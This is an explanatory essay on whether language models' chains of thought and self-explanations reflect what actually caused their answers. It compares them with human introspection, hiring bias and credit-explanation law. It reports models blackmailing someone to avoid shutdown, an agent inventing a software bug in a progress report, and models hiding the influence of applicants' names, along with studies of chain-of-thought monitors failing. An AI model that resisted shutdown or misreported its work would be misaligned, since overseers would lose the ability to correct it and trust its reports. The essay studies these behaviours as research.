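On this account, a hint works much like the dark flat that made Ana's flat seem brighter. A model may reach B because of the facts it recalled, and recall those facts partly because of the hint. Its chain of thought then gives its reasons correctly but leaves out why it came up with those reasons. That is a fairly accurate answer for a reader who only wants to know the model's reasons. But the reader can't use it to tell whether the evidence supports B, because it doesn't show which facts the model would have brought up without the hint.

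Macar and colleagues chose questions on which the hint worked and reasoning chains that didn't mention it, so the study doesn't show how common nudging is. The hinted answers were also wrong, so the reasoning must have contained mistakes or left out facts. Gradual nudging explains how this happened without the model trying to hide anything, but it doesn't make the reasoning accurate.

They found something similar in a more realistic task. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, based on résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The names affected how often certain kinds of sentences appeared in the chain of thought, and those sentences affected the decision. For example, remarks that an applicant was overqualified often led to a rejection. Such a remark may be a real reason for the decision and a fair description of the résumé. But if the model is more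 likely to make it about an applicant with a particular name, the chain of thought leaves out the name's influence, which is what the applicant would most want to know about.

### Is a mention enough?

A model can mention an influence without describing its effect correctly. Macar and colleagues also studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some chains of thought contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers removed this idea and kept it from coming back, the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. A reader who took survival as the model's motive could be wrong, although self-preservation might still have influenced the model in ways it didn't write down.

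Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers need one kind of evidence to show that a chain reflects the model's computation, and another to show that a monitor can use it to detect some behaviour. (A monitor is a person or program that checks the model's work.)

In their first study, the researchers had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied statements identifying a flaw. When they suppressed this pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote was connected to how it decided. They then had three OpenAI models judge whether its analyses were correct, partially correct or incorrect.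 The judges saw the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and the right answer, but their majority rating was correct only 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. So a monitor can fail even when the chain of thought isn't the problem.

The second study was a hint experiment with the same model. The researchers picked 22 cases. In half of them, a supposed expert had swayed the model to a wrong answer, and in the rest the model had kept the right one. GPT-5.4, which was again given the right answer, sorted all 22 correctly. But it could have done so without reading the reasoning, because the swayed answers were exactly the wrong ones, so its success doesn't show that the reasoning contributed anything.

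In this study, 73% of the chains mentioned the expert, which would count as evidence of faithfulness in a standard hint experiment. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of finding a specific place inside the model where the expert's opinion took effect, but none worked, so they couldn't check whether the opinion affected the answers in the way the chains described. They don't conclude that the chains are unfaithful, since the effect may be spread across the network or their methods may be too weak to find it.

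They imagine a university that wants to use this model as a tutor. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by an appeal to authority, at least in cases like those they tested. But it couldn't show students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer, even when the chain mentions the expert.

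## Can a language model report the causes of its answers as people can?

A student who wants to know how an AI tutor got its answer could also ask it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, how it had added 36 and 59. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95, which is how most people learn to add at school.

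In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the network's parts affected one another and found that it had used a different method. Some parts estimated the total, while others computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. Claude's explanation was right that the 6 and the 9 determined the last digit, but the network didn't find the first digit by carrying the 1.

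Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but it has to learn to do arithmetic inside the network, without any text showing it how.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain themselves in a similar way, by giving a cause that their culture considers plausible. Someone who knew nothing about Claude's network would also have guessed that it carried the 1, so the explanation contains no sign of special self-knowledge. One difference is that the school method is a reasonable theory of how people add, because many of them were at school. It is a poor theory of how Claude adds. (Whether to call this confabulation depends on whether a model can be sincere, which nobody has established.)

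### Reporting random preferences

To test whether models can do more than repeat common explanations, researchers need decisions that common sense can't explain. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues created such decisions in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by giving random preferences to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The experiment resembles the one in which Morris and colleagues compared people's reported and fitted weights, and Adam Morris worked on both.

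The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The two options in each kind of choice differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He always chose the option with the higher weighted sum, the same kind of sum that Morris and colleagues used for people.

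They then fine-tuned both models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on 50 choices by each decision-maker, or 5,000 in total. The examples included the options and the choices but never the weights.

Afterwards, the models made 50 new choices on behalf of each decision-maker. The weights that best fitted these choices correlated at 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the researchers had assigned, so the models had largely adopted the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the models could have worked out the weights.

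The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the ones that fitted the models' choices.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| From the original models, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| On 100 new decision-makers, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
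| On 100 new decision-makers, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo can't explain the second row. But a correlation of 0.54 is modest, since the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed each one the assigned weights of 50 decision-makers as the correct answers and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The assigned weights differed slightly from the ones the models had adopted, so a model that recited every assigned weight would have scored 0.84 or 0.87. The trained models came fairly close to that.

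The fine-tuning on choices didn't include the new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who was buying cereal. The models had to rely on their existing ideas of what each would like, and the training also made their reports about those ideas more accurate.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the best result for people, from the study by Morris and colleagues, is a correlation of about 0.80, so the trained models come close to human accuracy. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while the figures for the models cover 500 weights from 100 decision-makers at once. The people also had no training in self-report.

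Like the people, the models rated a list of attributes that the researchers had chosen, and they might have mentioned much less unprompted.

### Why accurate reports don't settle whether models introspect

Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether their models introspected. Fine-tuning may have separately changed how a model chooses for Macbeth and what it says about Macbeth's tastes. The model's report would then be accurate even if it didn't draw on the process behind the model's choices.

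The same could happen to a person. Suppose Ana's mother often told her as a child that noise is unbearable. Ana might grow up to avoid noisy flats and to say that she hates noise, having learned each separately from her mother. Her explanation would be true, but it wouldn't come from introspection. Researchers could test whether a model's reports come from introspection by changing the weights it uses for its choices directly inside the network, without more training, and checking whether its reports change to match.

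The comparison with the original models is also limited, because they had no examples of Macbeth's choices, whereas the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had watched all 100 of a person's choices. A fairer comparison would be between the fine-tuned model and another model that had studied the same 50 choices but described Macbeth as a third party. If the second model did equally well, there would be no reason to credit the first with special knowledge of itself. Because the models were playing characters, it isn't clear whether they were reporting their own preferences or facts they had learned about Macbeth.

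The results for the new decision-makers don't close this gap. The models draw on common knowledge about Jean Valjean, so another model might predict many of the weights.

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), an earlier study, did compare models with observers. The researchers trained models to predict features of the answers they would give to a question, without giving the answers. Each model predicted its own answers better than other models did, even when the researchers had trained the others on its answers. This is better evidence that a model has information about itself that an observer lacks, though the result held only for simple tasks.

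It is also information about what a model would answer, not why. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a model could work out its answer internally and then report the feature that the question asks about. Ana could similarly imagine a flat, notice that she wanted it, and predict that she would take it. She might be right every time and still not know that the previous flat had affected her.

### Which internal states can a model put into words?

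Another approach is to plant a concept inside a model and ask whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's network. He told the model that someone might have planted a thought and asked whether it detected one. The conversation's text gave no clue to the concept, so a correct answer had to depend on the model's internal state. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

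*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines which of a model's internal states it can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparison with the brain, noting that people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processing that controls their posture.

The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It uses the vectors that pass through the network's layers. A small change to the vector h at layer ℓ changes the vectors at the final layer, from which the model picks the current token and later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix:

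J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

To read a particular vector, the researchers calculate

lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W · norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later. The averaging isolates the vector's general effect on the model's output from its effect in any one context. The logit lens, which Zaman and Srivastava used to find traces of the word "professor", leaves out J<sub>ℓ</sub> and is less reliable in the earlier layers.

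Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern at each layer. The J-space consists of everything that can be formed by combining a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the network's activity.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the network's usual pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part separately at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest, although the J-space part held only 6–7% of the pattern's variation.

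They also ran a version of Lindsey's test, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. However, they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so this seems to test whether a model can name a planted concept, which is easier than noticing that there is one.

### When reports and behaviour come apart

The experiments most relevant to self-explanation are those in which a model used information without reporting it. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar for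 eight passages.

In another experiment, a model continued text that had line breaks at a regular width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings as it wrote. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model correctly answered 46. They then replaced any number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties. The model now reported 65 characters, but the change didn't affect where it broke its lines.

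These results are a little like those of P.S., the split-brain patient who explained the shovel without knowing about the snow. In both cases, an action and the report about it depended on different routes, and someone had interfered with one of them. The interference in Claude's case was artificial, so the experiments don't show how often its reports normally fail to match its behaviour. Without interference, its answers about language and line length were nearly always correct.

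They do show that information can affect what a model does without being in a form the model can report. A hint might affect an answer in this way. Asking the model about the hint could then bring it into the J-space, as asking about line length brought in the count. But the model might only be reporting that the prompt contains a hint, which it could do whether or not the hint affected its answer.

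Even when a model can report the steps in its reasoning, it may be unable to report how it got from one to the next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The model could presumably put these results into words, but they don't show how it got 21 from 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer when asked how it had added 36 and 59. The difference between a model's results and the process that produced them resembles Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between mental content and mental processes.

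In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest, as in choice blindness. They think the J-space may have a similar limit and cite the addition case as evidence, but they say researchers haven't documented this well enough yet.

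### Objections and replications

Gurnee and colleagues say some link between the J-lens and a model's reports is to be expected, because they built the lens from effects on what the model says. They find it more surprising that the model also uses the same patterns in silent reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, it answered "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

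The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how they relate to one another. This limits its use for explanations, which have to state that one thing led to another. The lens also reads only concepts that have a single token, so it can miss much of what a model could report.

Another commentary came from four researchers connected with Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious. One of them, Dillon Plunkett, led the study of random preferences. The four saw strong evidence that some of a model's internal states are available for both reasoning and report. They were less convinced that these states belong to a single system, because unrelated mechanisms might make different states available. If so, a model that can accurately report one kind of influence might still be unable to report another.

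Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of language models, tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. He considers the core claims replicated, but his results were mixed. Swapping patterns had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The tests on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, and he thinks the cause could be mistakes in his setup or a less capable model. On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test gave no clear evidence that the model had used the step.

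Anthropic invited all these comments and sent Nanda an early draft, but his replication used a different company's model and he reported its failures. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI site Hugging Face, also tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. We can't yet tell from any of this how well other models can report what influenced their decisions.

### How far does the comparison with people hold?

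A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, so it is more like thinking aloud than explaining a decision afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this when they suppressed the strongest patterns in Sonnet 4.5's J-space. Its scores on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. They suggest that the model was using the written steps to store information it would otherwise have had to hold internally. Ericsson and Simon thought people who think aloud report what is in short-term memory, so a chain of thought and thinking aloud seem alike in what they contain. They also seem alike in what they omit, since neither reliably includes influences that never reached short-term memory or the model's equivalent.

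However, speaking usually doesn't change how people do a task, while a model's written steps are part of how it gets the answer. Its chain of thought is therefore more likely than a person's commentary to have affected the decision. This doesn't apply to explanations that a model gives afterwards, such as Claude's account of its addition, which are more like the shoppers' explanations of their stockings.

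Language models could have a memory advantage over people when explaining a decision afterwards. What people hold in mind fades within seconds, so on the bus home Ana has to reconstruct much of what she was thinking in the flat. A language model can retrieve internal results from any earlier point in the conversation, as long as an earlier layer computed them. When a user asks why it chose B, it could in principle use the results from when it made the choice. The addition case suggests that models don't always do this, or that those results don't contain the method in a usable form.

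Both people and models learn to explain themselves largely from other people's explanations. This supports the comparison, but learning this way is a bigger problem for models. When Ana says she wanted somewhere quiet, she is using a theory about people, and it will often be true of her. A model that gives a standard human reason is applying a theory about people to a different kind of system, so its explanation can sound as natural as a person's but be less likely to be true. However, models aren't limited to such theories. The fine-tuned models could partly report Macbeth's random taste in condos, even though nobody had written it down. A model's own explanations also help observers predict its decisions slightly better than other models' explanations do.

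Giving reasons can also change later decisions, in models as well as in people. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections on the ethical principles that applied, but didn't train it to do the tasks themselves. They then tested it on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average score, on a scale from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest), fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

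This fits Cushman's view that people can improve their later decisions by finding reasons for earlier ones. It also complicates tests of self-knowledge, because if a model or a person starts to act on the reasons they give, their explanations become more accurate even though they have learned nothing about how they used to decide.

Training may reward a model for giving reasons that look good, much as social approval may reward people. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer sensible explanations, the model can score well with one that is convincing but false. Some of the shoppers who denied that position influenced them may likewise have wanted to avoid looking silly. This similarity is a reason to be careful with both kinds of explanation. Plunkett and colleagues mention a widespread view that developers shouldn't train leading models directly on their chains of thought, because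 this could encourage deception. Their own method trains models on accurate reports instead, but they could do this only because they had chosen the weights themselves, and for most decisions nobody knows the true weights.

Models differ most from people in how well their explanations can be checked. Nobody can rerun Ana's afternoon, because she would remember the first visit. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, with and without a hint, and it won't remember earlier attempts. They can also change its internal activity and see what happens to its answer and its explanation. People have to accept some uncertainty about one another's reasons because they can't run such tests, but researchers have much less reason to accept it about models. Ordinary users still have to accept some, since they can remove a hint and ask again but can't look inside models such as Claude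 or ChatGPT.

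## Which omissions make an explanation misleading?

Unlike a chatbot's user, a rejected job applicant can't easily try again under another name to see whether the name mattered. They usually have only the employer's explanation, which may leave out the deciding reason even if every reason it gives is true and respectable.

### Hiring decisions by people

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six experiments in which people made hiring or college admissions decisions about candidates who differed in sex or race. Participants justified biased choices by exaggerating the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which made them look unbiased to others and to themselves. In one experiment, which Axt (2018) describes in *The Judgment Bias Task*, participants chose between two fictional college applicants with different strengths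 and favoured the Black applicant whichever strengths the researchers had assigned.

Swapping the candidates' sexes reveals the bias. Suppose 100 evaluators compare a well-educated man with a more experienced woman, and 70 choose the man, saying that education matters most. Another 100 see the same applications with the sexes swapped, and 70 again choose the man, this time citing his experience. The better-educated candidate was therefore chosen by 70 evaluators in the first group but only 30 in the second, though only the candidates' sexes had changed. If nobody favoured women, about 40 of the 70 who praised the man's education would have chosen the other candidate if the sexes had been swapped. The other 30 would have chosen the better-educated candidate either way. All 70 gave the same explanation, and nobody could tell from a single choice whether an evaluator was among the 40 or the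 30.

The exaggerated criterion may also be a real cause of the choice. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people produce such justifications while they are still evaluating the candidates, and not only afterwards as a strategy. An evaluator might come to think education matters because the man has more of it, and then choose him for his education. "I chose him for his education" would then be a correct statement of her reason, but it would leave out why education counted for so much.

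In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported a similar shift when people judged applicants for stereotypically male jobs, such as police chief. According to *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), the applicant's sex affected how important participants thought qualities such as toughness or communication skills were for the job, in a way that favoured men. It didn't affect how they rated applicants on those qualities. People who shifted their criteria also considered themselves more objective. When Uhlmann and Cohen had people commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared, which suggests that the flexible criteria helped cause it.

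Tierney, Uhlmann and colleagues designed a larger version of this study to test it against rival predictions. One was that participants would favour women for political reasons, and another was that they would see through the study's purpose. Some of Uhlmann's other findings had failed to hold up in much larger samples. The 2005 study is therefore more useful as an illustration of how criteria can shift than as a guide to whom evaluators favour today.

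### Hiring decisions by language models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether language models do something similar. The study used 111 real résumés from the IT sector and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

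In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the bias close to zero. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. These differences persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

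Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex in any of the settings where a model was biased. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of them.

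One résumé listed about 20 years of IT experience, much of it in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude noted the military background and the poor format, but decided that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude praised the same experience but rejected him because the format and the lack of experience at modern tech companies might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one. But Claude gave the same weaknesses more weight for Todd than for Tamika, much as the human evaluators had done with strengths.

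Race or sex may not have been decisive in all 63 cases. If a model's decisions vary from run to run, it may accept a résumé once and reject it the next time under the same name. The gap in interview rates is better evidence, because random variation should affect both groups equally.

Karvonen and Marks also tested the influence of race and sex inside four models with public weights. In each model's vectors, they found a direction, u, that separated the demographic groups. They then changed every vector v to

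v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the vector's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages were 3 and −1, for example, every vector would move to 1, and the model could no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. This brought the bias below 2.5 percentage points in every test. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, rather than Emory. So in these models, at least, the researchers had good evidence of a cause that the explanations left out. They couldn't do the same with Claude, because its weights aren't public.

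### Is omission worse than adding a false reason?

Leaving out a real cause is arguably worse than including irrelevant factors, at least for someone who reads explanations to catch a particular kind of decision. A careful reader may still find the real cause among irrelevant factors, but cannot find it in an explanation that omits it.

Suppose an applicant's sex is decisive in 5% of an employer's rejections. If the employer's explanations mention sex in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others, a mention raises the probability that sex was decisive from 5% to about 17%, and the absence of a mention lowers it to about 1%. If the explanations never mention sex, or always do, the probability stays at 5%. An employer can therefore hide a cause by listing every possible cause every time, as well as by leaving it out. The long list does at least give the reader an idea of what to investigate.

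A missing cause can sometimes be recovered. Karvonen and Marks found one by comparing explanations of the same résumé under different names, and METR's monitor could usually tell that a model had used a clue even if the model hadn't needed to write about it. But Karvonen and Marks could rerun the decision many times, and METR's monitor was helped by reading answers to problems that were very hard to solve honestly. Todd Baker would have had only one rejection and one set of reasons, so he couldn't have made such a comparison.

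The argument also applies only to the factor the reader is looking for. If a spelling mistake made an employer very slightly less keen on an applicant, a rejection letter that doesn't mention it does him little harm. It would be worse for the letter to say falsely that he lacked experience with cloud computing, because he might then spend six months on a course. Often an explanation both leaves out a real reason and adds a false one, or it isn't clear which it does, as with GPT-5.2's claim that its self-driving car shouldn't swerve, after which it swerved to save women.

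### Where the law draws the line

In the United States, Regulation B limits what lenders can leave out when they explain why they refused credit. They must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required credit score, or that the refusal was due to internal policy.

Lenders may omit minor factors from the reasons they give an applicant, but not principal ones. The CFPB, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary (as amended from July 2025) that lenders don't have to give any particular number of reasons, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender uses a scoring system, it can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not understand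 how that factor relates to creditworthiness.

Which reasons count as principal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. For scoring systems, the commentary allows the lender, among other methods, to identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The invented scores below show that these two methods can identify different factors.

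| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 17 | 30 |

The applicant's largest shortfall compared with people who just passed was 10 points, for time at her address. Compared with all applicants, it was 20 points, for her debts. If the lender gave only one of these reasons, either would be accurate, but she would learn more from the first about what kept her from narrowly passing.

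The rule still allows some unhelpful explanations. According to the CFPB, lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants could guess that the period was too short. But an applicant who reads "number of bank accounts" might not know whether to open an account or close one.

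EU law puts more emphasis on how the decision works. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people in her position have a right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which decides how much the person may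 see.

A complete explanation could therefore fail the court's test while a much shorter one passed. The court in effect suggests giving people a counterfactual. "With an income of €2,000 a month you would have passed" leaves out nearly everything about the system but gives the applicant information she can use.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of some decisions that companies or public bodies make with the help of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act's original timetable, this right was to apply from August 2026. The article doesn't define "main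 elements", so courts may have to decide how many factors an explanation must include.

None of these rules would necessarily have exposed the influence of Todd Baker's name. Regulation B covers credit, not jobs. An employer who based an explanation under Article 86 on Claude's reasoning could sincerely say that the main elements of the decision were experience and presentation. People can't disclose a principal reason they don't know about, even if the law requires it.

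### A working criterion

These cases suggest that an omission is misleading if the missing factor would change the answer to the listener's question or what the listener may justifiably do. The test depends on the question because people select causes to suit the question they are answering. It also considers what the listener may do because the law gives people a right to explanations on the grounds that they may want to correct a mistake, apply again or challenge the decision.

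The same omission can be harmless in one conversation and misleading in another, even if nothing about Ana's decision changes. When her friend asked why she took the flat, Ana said it was quiet and close to work. Leaving out the friendly agent doesn't mislead a friend who was only making conversation. But if the friend plans to look for a similar flat on Ana's behalf, leaving out the light is misleading, because the friend may waste an afternoon on dark flats. If Ana hadn't yet signed and had asked for advice, the dark flat she saw just before would matter too, because a friend who knew about it might sensibly suggest that she see her preferred flat again on another day.

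Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because her income is too low and because her file shows an unpaid debt, and either reason would have been enough. The bank mentions only her income. Removing the debt alone wouldn't have changed the decision, but if she finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the bank will refuse her again because of the debt. If the debt is a clerical error, she has also lost the chance to correct it. Leaving out the debt therefore misleads her, while leaving out a factor that lowered her score by one point when she was 20 points short probably doesn't.

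In the biased hiring decision, an explanation that cites only experience is misleading if the name made the difference. Todd Baker might ask why he was rejected when someone with the same résumé was accepted, and experience can't explain the difference. He might also have grounds for a complaint.

Applicants whom the model would have rejected anyway are a less clear case. Claude's average interview rate in this setting was 39%. Suppose the rate was 34% for White applicants and 44% for Black applicants with the same résumés. Of 100 White applicants, the model would reject 66. If a Black name never hurt anyone's chances, 10 of those 66 would have got an interview with a Black name, and the other 56 would still have been rejected. For the 56, race doesn't change the answer to "why was I rejected?" But it may still change what they can justifiably do, since all 66 went through a biased process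 and none of them can tell which group they are in. By the second part of the criterion, the explanation misleads all 66.

An explanation can be misleading by this criterion even if nobody lied, because the criterion applies to what the listener doesn't learn, whatever the reason for the omission. The evaluator who came to value education may sincerely believe that she always valued it.

The criterion gives no clear answer in some cases, such as when many small influences matter only in combination. If a hint nudged a model's reasoning in many small ways, an explanation could mention the hint as their common source. There may be no such source when a dozen unrelated details each made a flat slightly more appealing.

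Listeners can also have conflicting interests. A bank that reveals which details would have changed its decision helps honest applicants improve their chances, but may also help dishonest ones cheat. The EU court left the conflict with trade secrets to be settled case by case, and the criterion offers little more guidance than that.

The word "justifiably" also depends on moral and legal views that people disagree about. Suppose an interviewer chooses between two equally good applicants, and prefers one because that applicant supports her football club. She tells the other that the successful applicant had slightly more experience, which is true and also influenced her. If he knew about the football, he would feel badly treated, and he might be right. But people disagree about whether employers may choose colleagues they expect to get on with. Until they agree, we can't use the criterion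 to decide whether she misled him about anything he was entitled to act on.
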